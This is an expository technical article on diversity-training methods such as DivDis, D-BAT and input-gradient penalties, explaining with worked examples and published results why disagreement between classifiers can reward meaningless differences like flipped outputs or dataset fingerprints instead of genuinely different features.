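# How models trained to be diverse can differ in meaningless ways

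## What diversity objectives ask of a set of classifiers

A classifier is a function, here a trained neural network, that assigns a label to an input such as a photograph. Ordinary training produces one classifier from a set of labelled examples. Diversity methods train two or more classifiers to fit the same labels and add a term to the training loss, the *diversity objective*, that rewards the classifiers for differing in some other respect. The aim is for each classifier to capture a different interpretation of the labels, but this may not happen because classifiers can differ in a great many other ways.

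*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier sorts them by animal and another by background. Both label every training photograph correctly, so the training labels give no reason to prefer either one. Both would also do equally well on held-out photographs of the same kind. They disagree only on photographs like one of a cow in the desert, which the animal classifier labels "cow" and the background classifier labels "camel".

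Each of these functions is a *hypothesis*: one function from inputs to labels that fits the training data. The labelled photographs that every hypothesis must fit are the *source data*. *Target data* are unlabelled inputs from a different distribution, for instance a mixed batch of cows and camels on both backgrounds, and they serve to compare the hypotheses. *Underspecification* is the situation in which several hypotheses fit the source data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Lee and colleagues write the set of candidates as

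$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of functions under consideration, $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ on the source distribution $p$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Further testing on source data cannot separate the members of this set, because they make nearly the same predictions there. Where the members correspond to different readings of the label, as with the cows and camels, the underspecification is a *concept ambiguity*.

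If the task is to recognise animals, the background is a *spurious feature*. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for features that predict the true label in the training data but stop doing so once the distribution shifts. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task as well as on the image. If the task were to map deserts from holiday photographs, the camel would be the spurious feature. Lee and colleagues also point to a real case. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect drains and then do badly on the untreated patients for whom a diagnosis would matter.

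*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyses learning from several datasets ("environments") across which the spurious correlation may vary. If the correlation does not vary distinguishably across these environments, even unlimited data from them may not be enough to identify the intended feature.

### Why train several hypotheses

Ordinary training still settles on one candidate, and it strongly favours those that use the simplest predictive feature and ignore the others. This tendency is called *simplicity bias*. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as the feature allows. The paper demonstrates the bias on collages of four small images, one each from datasets of handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing and everyday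 objects. In the training collages, all four parts predicted the label. The four test sets each randomised every part but one. The researchers trained 32 models per experiment, with several popular regularisers and five repetitions, and every model relied on the handwritten digit alone. None beat chance on the other three parts, although the same small network could learn each of those parts when it was the only predictive one.

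Training again with a new random seed is a poor way to find a classifier that interprets the data differently. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in one setting, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure that lowers a network's loss in small steps, favors a spurious feature.

One reason to train several hypotheses is to recover a feature that ordinary training leaves unused. Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds, after removing every training image in which bird and background did not match. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst. A single ordinary model reached 7.0%. Training two models independently and using a few target labels to pick the better one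 gave 36.0%. Two heads trained to differ, with the same selection step, reached 82.4%, so the gain over the independent pair came from the diversity training.

Another reason to train diverse classifiers is to find inputs where the meaning of a label is in doubt. A single model's confidence is a poor guide to these inputs, as *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates with a toy problem. One feature determines the label and a spurious feature correlates with it, so most training points lie near a diagonal line. A model that has learned the correlation also bases its uncertainty on it, so it can be confident and wrong away from the diagonal. Similarly, a classifier that relies on the background would confidently label the desert cow a camel. Two classifiers that learned different meanings for the label would disagree about the cow, which would flag it as an ambiguous input.

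Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and colleagues at the company Aligned AI have built a research programme called *concept extrapolation* around this second use. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal from the narrow context that defined it and extending it safely to a more general one. The paper uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain occurred together, and a stopped heart was the easy one to measure. An artificial police officer that defined death as a stopped heart would arrest heart transplant surgeons. On this account, human concepts mostly refer to sets of correlated features, and problems start when those features stop occurring together. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong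 said that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes several.

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old, probably apocryphal story about a tank detector that had learned to detect the weather instead. They fine-tuned a pretrained image model on tanks in bright light and empty forests in gloom, and it separated the two by brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled images with a weaker bias to propose a second hypothesis. The two images on which the hypotheses disagreed most were enough to show what each hypothesis was.

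The company's fullest published test concerns a game-playing agent. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) uses a platform game whose training levels always place the rewarded coin at the far right, so getting the coin and going right earn the same reward. In new levels with the coin in a random place, a conventionally trained agent collected it 59.13% of the time, barely more than the 55.50% of a simple policy that always moves right. The company's algorithm explored 50 such levels without any reward information and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin 65.42% of the time. The figure rose to 71.70% when a person gave a single bit of feedback by choosing between the candidates after seeing one characteristic image for each. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders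 cannot tell why its second hypothesis was the coin and not some other regularity in the levels. They can investigate that question for the methods below, whose losses are published.

### DivDis: independent predictions on target data

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. It uses one network with a shared *feature extractor*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and several *heads*, small classifiers on top of it. Each head is one hypothesis. Write $f_i$ for head $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ for its prediction on a target input. The training loss is

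$$\sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)\Big] + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on source data, which is small when a head gives the correct labels high probability. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the other two terms, both of which use target data:

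$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i,\hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is the sum of $P\log(P/Q)$ over all outcomes. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise. In the left-hand formula, $p(\hat{y}_i,\hat{y}_j)$ is the joint distribution of the two heads' predictions on the target data, and $p(\hat{y}_i)\otimes p(\hat{y}_j)$ is what that distribution would be if the predictions were independent. The divergence between them is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one head's prediction helps to predict the other's. The right-hand formula compares the proportion of the target data that a head assigns to each label with a preset distribution $p(y)$, often the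 label proportions of the source data.

Take four target photographs, one for each combination of animal and background, and two heads that always give their preferred label a probability of 0.9. To estimate the joint distribution, multiply the heads' probabilities for each pair of labels on each photograph, then average over photographs. For an animal head and a background head all four pairs come out at 0.25, exactly the product of the marginals, and the mutual information is 0. For two copies of the animal head the matching pairs get 0.41 each and the mismatched pairs 0.09 each, so that (with natural logarithms)

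$$0.82\ln\frac{0.41}{0.25} + 0.18\ln\frac{0.09}{0.25} \approx 0.222.$$

A head that gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 on every target photograph also has zero mutual information with any other head, because its predictions never vary. The label-proportion term is included to penalize this degenerate solution. Measured against an even split, the term is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.368$ for the constant head and 0 for the animal and background heads.

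Each training step draws a labelled batch from the source data and an unlabelled batch from the target data, computes the full loss, and updates the extractor and all heads together. After training, the procedure ranks target inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are. A person labels the top few (16 in most of the experiments), and the procedure selects the head that is most accurate on them.

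### D-BAT: one model after another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT, short for diversity-by-disagreement training. It uses separate models and trains them in sequence. The first model, $h_1$, comes from ordinary training and so tends to take up the simplest feature. With $h_1$ fixed, the second model, $h_2$, minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat{\mathcal{D}}} \mathcal{L}(h_2(x),y) + \alpha\sum_{\tilde{x}\in\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{ood}}} \mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1,h_2)\Big),$$

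$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1,h_2) = -\log\big(p^{(0)}_{h_1,\tilde{x}}\,p^{(1)}_{h_2,\tilde{x}} + p^{(1)}_{h_1,\tilde{x}}\,p^{(0)}_{h_2,\tilde{x}}\big).$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ is the source sample, $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{ood}}$ the target sample, $N$ a normalising count, $\mathcal{L}$ the classification loss and $\alpha$ the weight on disagreement. $p^{(y)}_{h,\tilde{x}}$ is the probability that model $h$ gives to class $y$ on target input $\tilde{x}$. The bracketed expression is the probability that labels sampled independently from the two models' predictions would differ. Its negative logarithm $\mathcal{A}$ is therefore large when the models agree. For a third model, the procedure averages this term over all earlier models. With more than two classes, it treats one model's predicted class as "1" and all others as "0".

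Let $h_1$ be the background classifier and $h_2$ the animal classifier, each giving probability 0.9 to the class it predicts and 0.1 to the other. They disagree on the desert cow, so the term is $-\ln(0.9\cdot 0.9 + 0.1\cdot 0.1) = -\ln 0.82 \approx 0.198$. They agree on the cow in the meadow, so the term is $-\ln 0.18 \approx 1.715$. The mean over all four photographs is about 0.957, compared with 1.715 if the second model copies the first. Most of the 0.957 comes from the photographs in which animal and background match. A second model can reduce that contribution only by making less confident or wrong predictions for cows on grass. It would then fit the source data poorly, unless it could distinguish target photographs from source photographs.

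DivDis and D-BAT reward different amounts of disagreement. DivDis's mutual information is lowest when two balanced heads disagree on half of the target inputs, while D-BAT's loss is lowest when they disagree on all of them. Benoit and colleagues showed how this affects linear classifiers in two dimensions. D-BAT recovered the intended classifier when the spurious feature contradicted the true label on every target point, and a sequential version of DivDis recovered it when the spurious feature was unrelated to the true label.

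The D-BAT loss comes from a worst-case argument. If some function is right on both source and target data, then the error of $h_1$ on the target data cannot exceed its largest disagreement there with any function that fits the source labels. Training $h_2$ to disagree with $h_1$ as much as possible on the target data approximates that worst case, and the unknown correct function should then lie closer to one of the two models. The argument is sound, but its maximum ranges over every function that fits the source labels, including functions that nobody would consider an interpretation of "cow".

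Pagliardini and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting with two binary features, the second model switches to the feature that the first ignored. Experiments with known features are consistent with this. In one, the colour and shape of digits both predicted the label in training. When the colours were randomised, an ordinary network scored 12.3%, close to chance for ten digits, while the better of two D-BAT models scored 90.2%. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but they found the dynamics unstable, and in a toy problem the joint procedure lost the simplest solution. They would rather keep that solution because nobody knows in advance whether the simplest feature is the spurious one.

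### Input gradients at right angles

The remaining family compares hypotheses at the source points themselves and needs no target data. An *input gradient* is the derivative of a model's output with respect to its input, and it shows which small changes to the input would move the prediction. Teney and colleagues' 2021 method trains a collection of classifiers $g_1,\dots,g_n$ in parallel, optionally on a shared feature extractor, and penalises each pair by

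$$\delta_{g_i,g_j}(\mathbf{h}) = \nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\, g_i^{\star}(\mathbf{h}) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\, g_j^{\star}(\mathbf{h}).$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}$ is the classifiers' input (the extracted features of a training image, or the image itself if there is no extractor), $g^{\star}$ is the score of the top predicted class, and $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}$ is the gradient with respect to $\mathbf{h}$. The full loss is the classification losses plus $\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}\sum_k \delta_{g_i,g_j}(\mathbf{h}^k)$, where the sums run over all pairs of classifiers and all training points $k$.

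The rationale comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. Near a training point, a classifier's output is roughly its value at that point plus the gradient times the distance moved. The labels determine the value, so it is about the same for all classifiers. If their gradients differ, their predictions diverge as inputs move away from the training data.

An earlier method reached nearly the same penalty from another direction. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, call two functions locally independent at a point if the small step that most increases one leaves the other unchanged. For very small steps the violation is proportional to the dot product of the gradients, which they normalise and square:

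$$\cos^2(\nabla f, \nabla g) = \frac{(\nabla f\cdot\nabla g)^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2\,\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) also uses this squared cosine and adds a second penalty on gradients that depart from the variation found in natural images.

As an example, each photograph can be reduced to two numbers, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and $b$ is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. Suppose the animal classifier's score for "cow" is $2a$ and the background classifier's is $2b$. At the training point $(1,1)$, a cow on grass, their gradients are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so the dot product and the squared cosine are both 0. A classifier that blends the features, with score $a+b$, has gradient $(1,1)$. Its dot product with the animal classifier's gradient is 2, and the squared cosine is $4/(4\cdot 2)=0.5$. For a copy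 of the animal classifier, these values are 4 and 1.

The two penalties differ in other cases. The dot product shrinks whenever a classifier's gradients shrink, whatever their direction. It can also be negative, so minimizing it favors gradients that point in opposite directions over gradients at right angles. The squared cosine doesn't depend on the gradients' length and is smallest when they are at right angles.

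Ross and colleagues show that if one adds tiny random Gaussian noise to an input, the mutual information between the resulting changes in the two outputs is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\cos^2)$, which is about 0.35 for the blended classifier above. The gradient methods therefore push towards independent outputs, as DivDis does. However, DivDis measures independence over a collection of real target images, while the gradient methods measure it over tiny perturbations in every direction around a training image, most of which no camera would produce.

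### When a difference is meaningful

The animal and background classifiers differ in the way these methods are after. Three requirements capture what is right about the pair:

1. The predictions differ on natural inputs, such as photographs that someone could actually take.
2. The difference follows a feature that predicts the label in the source data.
3. A person could recognise that feature as a reading of the label.

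A difference that meets all three is a *meaningful difference*. A *nuisance signal* is any information in the input that isn't a plausible interpretation of the label, such as sensor noise or image style.

Researchers disagree about whether recognition by a person belongs on the list. Teney and colleagues (2022) trained three models to answer questions about pictures. The models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different visual clues. They describe each model as a different understanding of the task, "possibly incomprehensible to humans". That position has some merit, because a regularity that predicts every source label is a candidate for what the label tracks, whether or not anyone can see it. DivDis's selection stage does not depend on recognition either, since a labeller who writes "cow" under the desert photograph favours the animal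 head without learning what the other head used.

The requirement that people be able to recognize how hypotheses differ is worth keeping mainly for uses in which a person must choose between them by looking. It matters less when labelled target data are used to select one. In the CoinRun experiment, the single bit of feedback was useful because the person could tell an image of reaching the coin from an image of reaching the wall. If the images had differed only in some imperceptible statistic, the person would have had to guess.

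None of the three losses contains a term for natural inputs or for recognisable features, and the papers that introduced or tested them already name several ways to score well without a meaningful difference:

- **Flipped or shifted outputs.** Lee and colleagues warn of an "adversary" that outputs the exact opposite of another head on the target data while relying on the same features. A head can also just move its threshold and hand out one label more often.
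- **Dataset fingerprints.** Pagliardini and colleagues concede that D-BAT fails to promote diverse features when telling source from target data is easier than learning a new feature. The second model can then keep the old feature and change its answers only on target images.
- **Directions that natural data never take.** Teney and colleagues observe in the 2022 paper that gradients can be orthogonal in dimensions along which natural images do not vary, including isolated pixel noise, and that such models may predict identically on every natural input.
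- **Texture, pixel patterns and adversarial features.** Some features do predict the source label and do change predictions on natural images, yet are nothing a person would recognise as the meaning of the label. Deep networks are also so sensitive to tiny perturbations that Pagliardini and colleagues, who used perturbed inputs to create disagreement in a two-dimensional toy problem, report that the approach does not work on complex high-dimensional inputs, where some small perturbation nearly always produces the disagreement.

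## Why disagreement alone cannot pick out meaningful hypotheses

A diversity objective can reward meaningless differences because fitting the source labels constrains predictions on the target data very little. Suppose a hypothesis class can express any labelling of any finite set of inputs, as Benoit and colleagues assume of neural networks. If there are $n$ target inputs, none of them in the source data, and $q$ possible labels, then functions in this class can match every source label and still label the target inputs in any of $q^n$ ways.

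The four photographs of cows and camels on grass and sand have $2^4 = 16$ possible labellings. In half of them, the cow on grass has the label "camel". Every cow on grass in the source data had the label "cow", but a sufficiently flexible function of the pixels can fit those labels and still give one new photograph a different label. With 1,000 target photographs, there are $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, a number with 302 digits.

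Lee and colleagues use the target data to shrink the set of candidates. They count two functions as the same hypothesis if their predictions match on every target input, which reduces an infinite set of functions to a finite set of labellings. They describe their set of candidates as an extension of the *Rashomon set*, the set of models in a given class that perform about equally well. But if the class can express any labelling, the finite set still has $q^n$ members.

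Requiring disagreement hardly narrows down the hypotheses, because most labellings disagree anyway. If someone labelled 1,000 photographs by tossing a coin, the labels would usually match any given labelling on between 470 and 530 of them. That is close to the half-and-half disagreement that DivDis rewards, yet the labels don't depend on any feature of the photographs. They are also useless, since fewer than one in a billion of all possible labellings get at least 600 photographs right.

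### Seven diverse hypotheses and no good one

Benoit and colleagues give a worst-case version of this for two classes in their Proposition 2. For $n$ target points, there is a set of $2n-1$ hypotheses in which any two disagree on at least half of the points, yet none has an accuracy above 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

The proof uses a *Hadamard matrix*, a square matrix whose entries are all $1$ or $-1$ and whose rows are at right angles to one another. For $n=4$, one such matrix, with $+$ standing for $1$ and $-$ for $-1$, is

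$$\begin{pmatrix} + & + & - & -\\ + & - & + & -\\ + & + & + & +\\ + & - & - & + \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let each column stand for a target photograph and each row for a hypothesis, with $1$ for "cow" and $-1$ for "camel". The dot product of two rows is the number of photographs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree. It is zero for any two different rows, so they agree on exactly half. The negative of a row disagrees with that row everywhere and with each other row on half of the photographs. The four rows and their negatives therefore give eight labellings, no two of which agree on more than half:

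| Rule | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal (the truth) | cow | cow | camel | camel | 4 |
| Background | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
| Always "cow" | cow | cow | cow | cow | 2 |
| "Cow" if animal and background match | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| Inverse of animal | camel | camel | cow | cow | 0 |
| Inverse of background | camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
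| Always "camel" | camel | camel | camel | camel | 2 |
| "Cow" if animal and background do not match | camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |

Without the truth, seven hypotheses remain, and none labels more than two photographs correctly. One is the exact inverse of the truth, so a person with a few target labels could turn it into a perfect classifier by swapping its answers. The other six label exactly half the photographs correctly, so swapping their answers does not improve them.

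The same construction works for any other truth. Changing the sign of every entry in each column where the first row differs from the truth turns that row into the truth and leaves the number of agreements between any two rows unchanged.

The two published losses do not treat all seven hypotheses alike. DivDis heavily penalises a pair of opposites, because each one's predictions determine the other's, and it also penalises a head that always gives the same answer. But the background and matching rules are independent of each other, and each labels half of the photographs "cow", so both of DivDis's target terms are zero for this pair. Both terms are also zero for the animal and background rules, so the loss does not favour the pair that contains the true rule. D-BAT's disagreement term is at its minimum for the background rule and its inverse, and each of those gets two photographs right.

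The paper's proof places no condition on $n$, but it needs one. With $n=3$, a hypothesis with an accuracy of at most 50% can get at most one point right. Only four labellings meet this limit, namely the inverse of the truth and the three that get a single point right. The proposition requires five. The construction needs a Hadamard matrix with $n$ rows, and *Constructing Hadamard matrices* (Cook, 2026) explains which sizes are possible. Repeated doubling gives one for every power of 2, and any size above 2 must be a multiple of 4. Mathematicians have found a matrix for every multiple of 4 up to 2,000, but as of August 2026, it was not known whether one exists for every larger multiple.

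This gap makes little practical difference. For example, given 1,003 target points, one can apply the construction to 1,000 of them and let the 1,999 hypotheses label the other three in any way. No two hypotheses then agree on more than 503 points, and none labels more than 503 (50.1%) correctly.

Benoit and colleagues extend the result to $q$ classes when $q$ is prime and $n$ is a power of $q$. In this case, there are $qn-1$ hypotheses such that any two agree on at most $1/q$ of the points and each is correct on at most $1/q$ of them. For example, with three classes and nine points, there are 26 such hypotheses, and each is correct on at most three points.

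### Adding more hypotheses

One response would be to train many hypotheses and let a few target labels pick the best. Choosing among a moderate number is cheap. Lee and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best of $N$ heads can be identified from

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

randomly chosen target labels, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. For $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 220 labels for 2 heads and 390 for 64. But a set that covered all $2^n$ labellings would have $\ln 2N = (n+1)\ln 2$, and the formula would then ask for more labels than there are target points. Someone with that many labels would have no need of the hypotheses. The approach can only work if a small set already contains a good one.

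Benoit and colleagues tested whether a larger set makes that more likely. They used Waterbirds-CC, the version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always match in training, and Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object. On Office-Home they trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. For each method and dataset they took the second-best of the pretrained networks they had tried and asked whether more hypotheses would close the gap to the best one. They used *oracle selection*, meaning that they reported the best hypothesis as judged by labelled test data. The figures are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and ordinary accuracy for Office-Home, in per cent:

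| Dataset and method | 2 hypotheses | 3 | 4 | 5 | Best network, 2 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 67.7 |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 79.2 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 70.7 |

None of the gaps closed. The D-BAT figures cannot fall, because the method doesn't change earlier models when it adds a new one. On Waterbirds-CC, the third, fourth and fifth D-BAT models reached only 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5% on their own. The small rise for DivDis with three heads is well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 6 to 10 points).

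DivDis did even worse with many heads. On Waterbirds-CC, the worst-group accuracy of its best head fell as the number of heads rose towards 64. This is weaker evidence for the counting argument than it looks, because the training may have failed to make the heads differ. Benoit and colleagues suspect that the diversity loss is poorly optimised beyond about eight heads, since it averages over all pairs. Two identical heads that confidently split the target data in half have a mutual information of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. With only two heads, that is the whole average, but among 64 heads they are one pair out of 2,016 and add only about 0.0003, so there is little pressure to separate them. They suggest that penalising the most similar pair instead of the average might work better. They did not try D-BAT at this scale because training 64 separate models would have taken too much compute.

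More heads do help when the data contain more predictive features than there are heads. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on the collages of four small images. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1% and on clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. The best accuracy on everyday objects rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, where guessing gives 50%. They conclude that using the right number of heads is crucial. But the collages have four predictive features by design, and on an ordinary dataset nobody knows the number in advance.

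Their reimplementation of Teney and colleagues' input-gradient method also improved with more models, but only on small images. With collages 16 pixels wide, using 16 models instead of 8 raised accuracy on everyday objects from 50.9% to 60.8%. At 32 pixels, neither 8 nor 16 models got above 52% on anything except the handwritten digits.

### When the hypothesis class is small

Lee and colleagues state that DivDis's heads will not become diverse where only one function can achieve a low training loss. This is true, but it is a useful safeguard only if the hypothesis class is restricted. If the class can express any labelling, there is never only one such function, because any function that fits the source data has countless variants that differ from it only on target inputs.

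The most encouraging demonstration of DivDis's coverage uses points in a square centred on the origin. The source data have one class in the upper left quadrant and the other in the lower right, while the target data fill all four quadrants. DivDis trained 20 heads, each a linear classifier, and their boundaries spread over the whole range of straight lines that fit the source data. This range includes the diagonal line that ordinary training tends to learn and the vertical line that is correct on the target data.

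This is possible because the boundaries are straight lines. The two source regions touch at the origin, so any line that separates them must pass through the origin and can only vary in angle between horizontal and vertical. As the line turns through those 90 degrees, it crosses each of the $n$ target points at most once, which allows at most $n+1$ labellings instead of $2^n$. Twenty lines spread evenly over this range would be less than 5 degrees apart, so whichever line was the true boundary, one of the 20 would misclassify at most about 2% of the target square. If the boundaries could take any shape, the same source data would permit every possible pattern of labels in the upper right and lower left quadrants, and 20 heads could cover almost none of them.

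A restriction has the same effect on the cows and camels. If a hypothesis can depend only on the animal and the background, it must label new photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand as the source data does. Only the two mixed photographs can be labelled either way, so just four of the 16 labellings are possible: the animal rule, the background rule, "cow" if either feature suggests a cow, and "cow" only if both do. Of the eight labellings in the Hadamard example, only the animal and background rules remain. In this small class, disagreement picks out the two meaningful hypotheses, but only because someone has already removed every nuisance signal from the input.

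### What training finds in practice

Neural networks can express far more functions than linear classifiers can, but training does not select among them at random. Benoit and colleagues repeated a version of the task in the square with a small neural network in place of the linear classifier. When the target data filled all four quadrants evenly, the sequential version of DivDis still found the vertical boundary, although the network could have learned a much more irregular one that disagreed with the first hypothesis just as often.

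To test this on images, they used the *agreement score*, which measures how consistently a learning method extends a labelling to new inputs. They labelled the source and target data with the predictions of a hypothesis that a diversity method had found. They then trained two new networks on those labels, starting from different random weights, and measured how often the two agreed on held-out images. If the labels follow a pattern that such networks readily learn, the two should mostly agree. If the labels are arbitrary, the two should agree less often, because they have no shared pattern to apply to new images.

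One experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with the classes split into two groups of five. In the source data, an unrelated labelling that networks learn easily always matched the true one. The true labelling scored 0.83, while a comparison hypothesis with true labels on the source data and random labels elsewhere scored 0.63. The hypotheses from D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, so they were about as easy for a network to extend as the true labelling. On Waterbirds, the D-BAT and DivDis hypotheses scored 0.89 and 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the true labelling and 0.55 for the partly random one. Two other kinds of network gave similarly high scores on CIFAR-10.

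These results make the worst case look unlikely in practice. Nearly all of the $2^n$ labellings resemble coin tosses, but the diversity methods did not produce one of these. A patternless labelling could satisfy the loss just as well, so the structure must come from the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

But a pattern that networks learn easily may not be one that a person would recognise. The CIFAR-10 hypotheses classified only 60.1% and 57.3% of balanced test images correctly, when guessing would give 50%, and the Waterbirds hypotheses had worst-group accuracies of 25.3% and 28.9%. Benoit and colleagues also describe an earlier search by Atanov and colleagues, who looked directly for CIFAR-10 labellings with high agreement scores and found many that do not correspond to human categories. When such a labelling matched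 the true one on all the training images and contradicted it on the test images, test accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% because the networks had learned the unintended labelling.

A high agreement score is therefore poor evidence that a hypothesis is useful. When DivDis started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its agreement score on Waterbirds fell from 0.91 to 0.86, while its worst-group accuracy rose from 28.9% to 81.3%.

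## Heads that flip or shift their outputs instead of using another feature

A second head can disagree with the first without learning a new feature, by using the same feature and reversing its answer whenever an input looks like target data. Both heads then label the source data correctly but give opposite answers on the target data. The theorem in D-BAT that appears to rule this out assumes that the inputs contain nothing that would let a model recognise target data.

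### D-BAT's theorem

Theorem 3.1 of Pagliardini and colleagues concerns inputs with two binary features, a colour $c$ and a shape $s$. In the source data, both features always equal the label $y$, and the two labels are equally common. The first model predicts $c$ and ignores the shape. The proof assumes the target data consists of the two combinations that never occur in the source data, $(c,s)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, in equal numbers. According to the theorem, the second model that minimises D-BAT's loss predicts $s$ and ignores the colour.

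The second model has only four probabilities to choose, one for each combination of colour and shape. Write $p_{cs}$ for the probability that it gives to label 1. To fit the source data it needs $p_{00}=0$ and $p_{11}=1$. Its disagreement term on the target data is

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log(1-p_{10})-\log p_{01}\big],$$

which reaches its minimum of zero only at $p_{10}=0$ and $p_{01}=1$. In all four cases the prediction equals the shape.

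Pagliardini and colleagues point out that the proof relies on target data in which the features occur in new combinations. They expect D-BAT to find varied features whenever the target data mix the features enough. But the proof relies just as much on the inputs containing only colour and shape, which is never true of photographs.

### A nuisance bit that marks the target data

In a constructed example, the inputs contain colour, shape and a nuisance bit $n$ that is 0 in every source input and 1 in every target input. The bit could represent noise from a different camera or traces of a different compression format. The target data contain all four combinations of colour and shape equally often, as a mixed batch of new photographs might.

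A function of $c$, $s$ and $n$ has eight values, and the source labels determine only two of them. None of the four values for target inputs is among those two. The second model can therefore use this rule:

$$h(c,s,n)=\begin{cases} c & \text{if } n=0,\\ 1-c & \text{if } n=1.\end{cases}$$

A second head can fit every source label and still give the opposite of the colour head's output on every target input. A head that uses shape disagrees with the colour head on only half of those inputs. D-BAT rewards disagreement on every target input, so its loss favours the flipped head over the shape head. If shape was the intended feature, the colour head and the flipped head are each right on half of the target inputs, so choosing between them doesn't improve accuracy.

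Minimising mutual information excludes this rule, as it does any exact inverse, which Lee and colleagues call an "adversary". But it doesn't exclude a partial flip. For example, the inputs might contain another bit $r$ that has nothing to do with the label, the colour or the shape and is 0 or 1 equally often in both datasets. If the second head flips the colour answer only when $n=1$ and $r=1$, it contradicts the colour head on a random half of the target inputs. All four pairs of answers are then equally common, so the mutual information is zero. The second head also predicts both labels equally often, so DivDis's label-proportion term is zero too. Both terms are also zero for the shape head.

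All four heads in this table fit the source data perfectly. The loss terms assume a confidence of 0.9, as in the earlier examples, and the last column takes shape as the intended feature:

| Second head | Agreement with colour head on target data | D-BAT's disagreement term | Mutual information | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (a copy) | 100% | 1.715 | 0.222 | 50% |
| Shape | 50% | 0.957 | 0 | 100% |
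| Colour, flipped when $n=1$ | 0% | 0.198 | 0.222 | 50% |
| Colour, flipped when $n=1$ and $r=1$ | 50% | 0.957 | 0 | 50% |

Training may be more likely to produce one head than the other even if their losses are equal. The partial flip depends on three bits at once, so simplicity bias should make it less likely if the shape is easy to learn. But if the shape is hard to learn and the nuisance bits are easy to read, simplicity bias could favour the flip.

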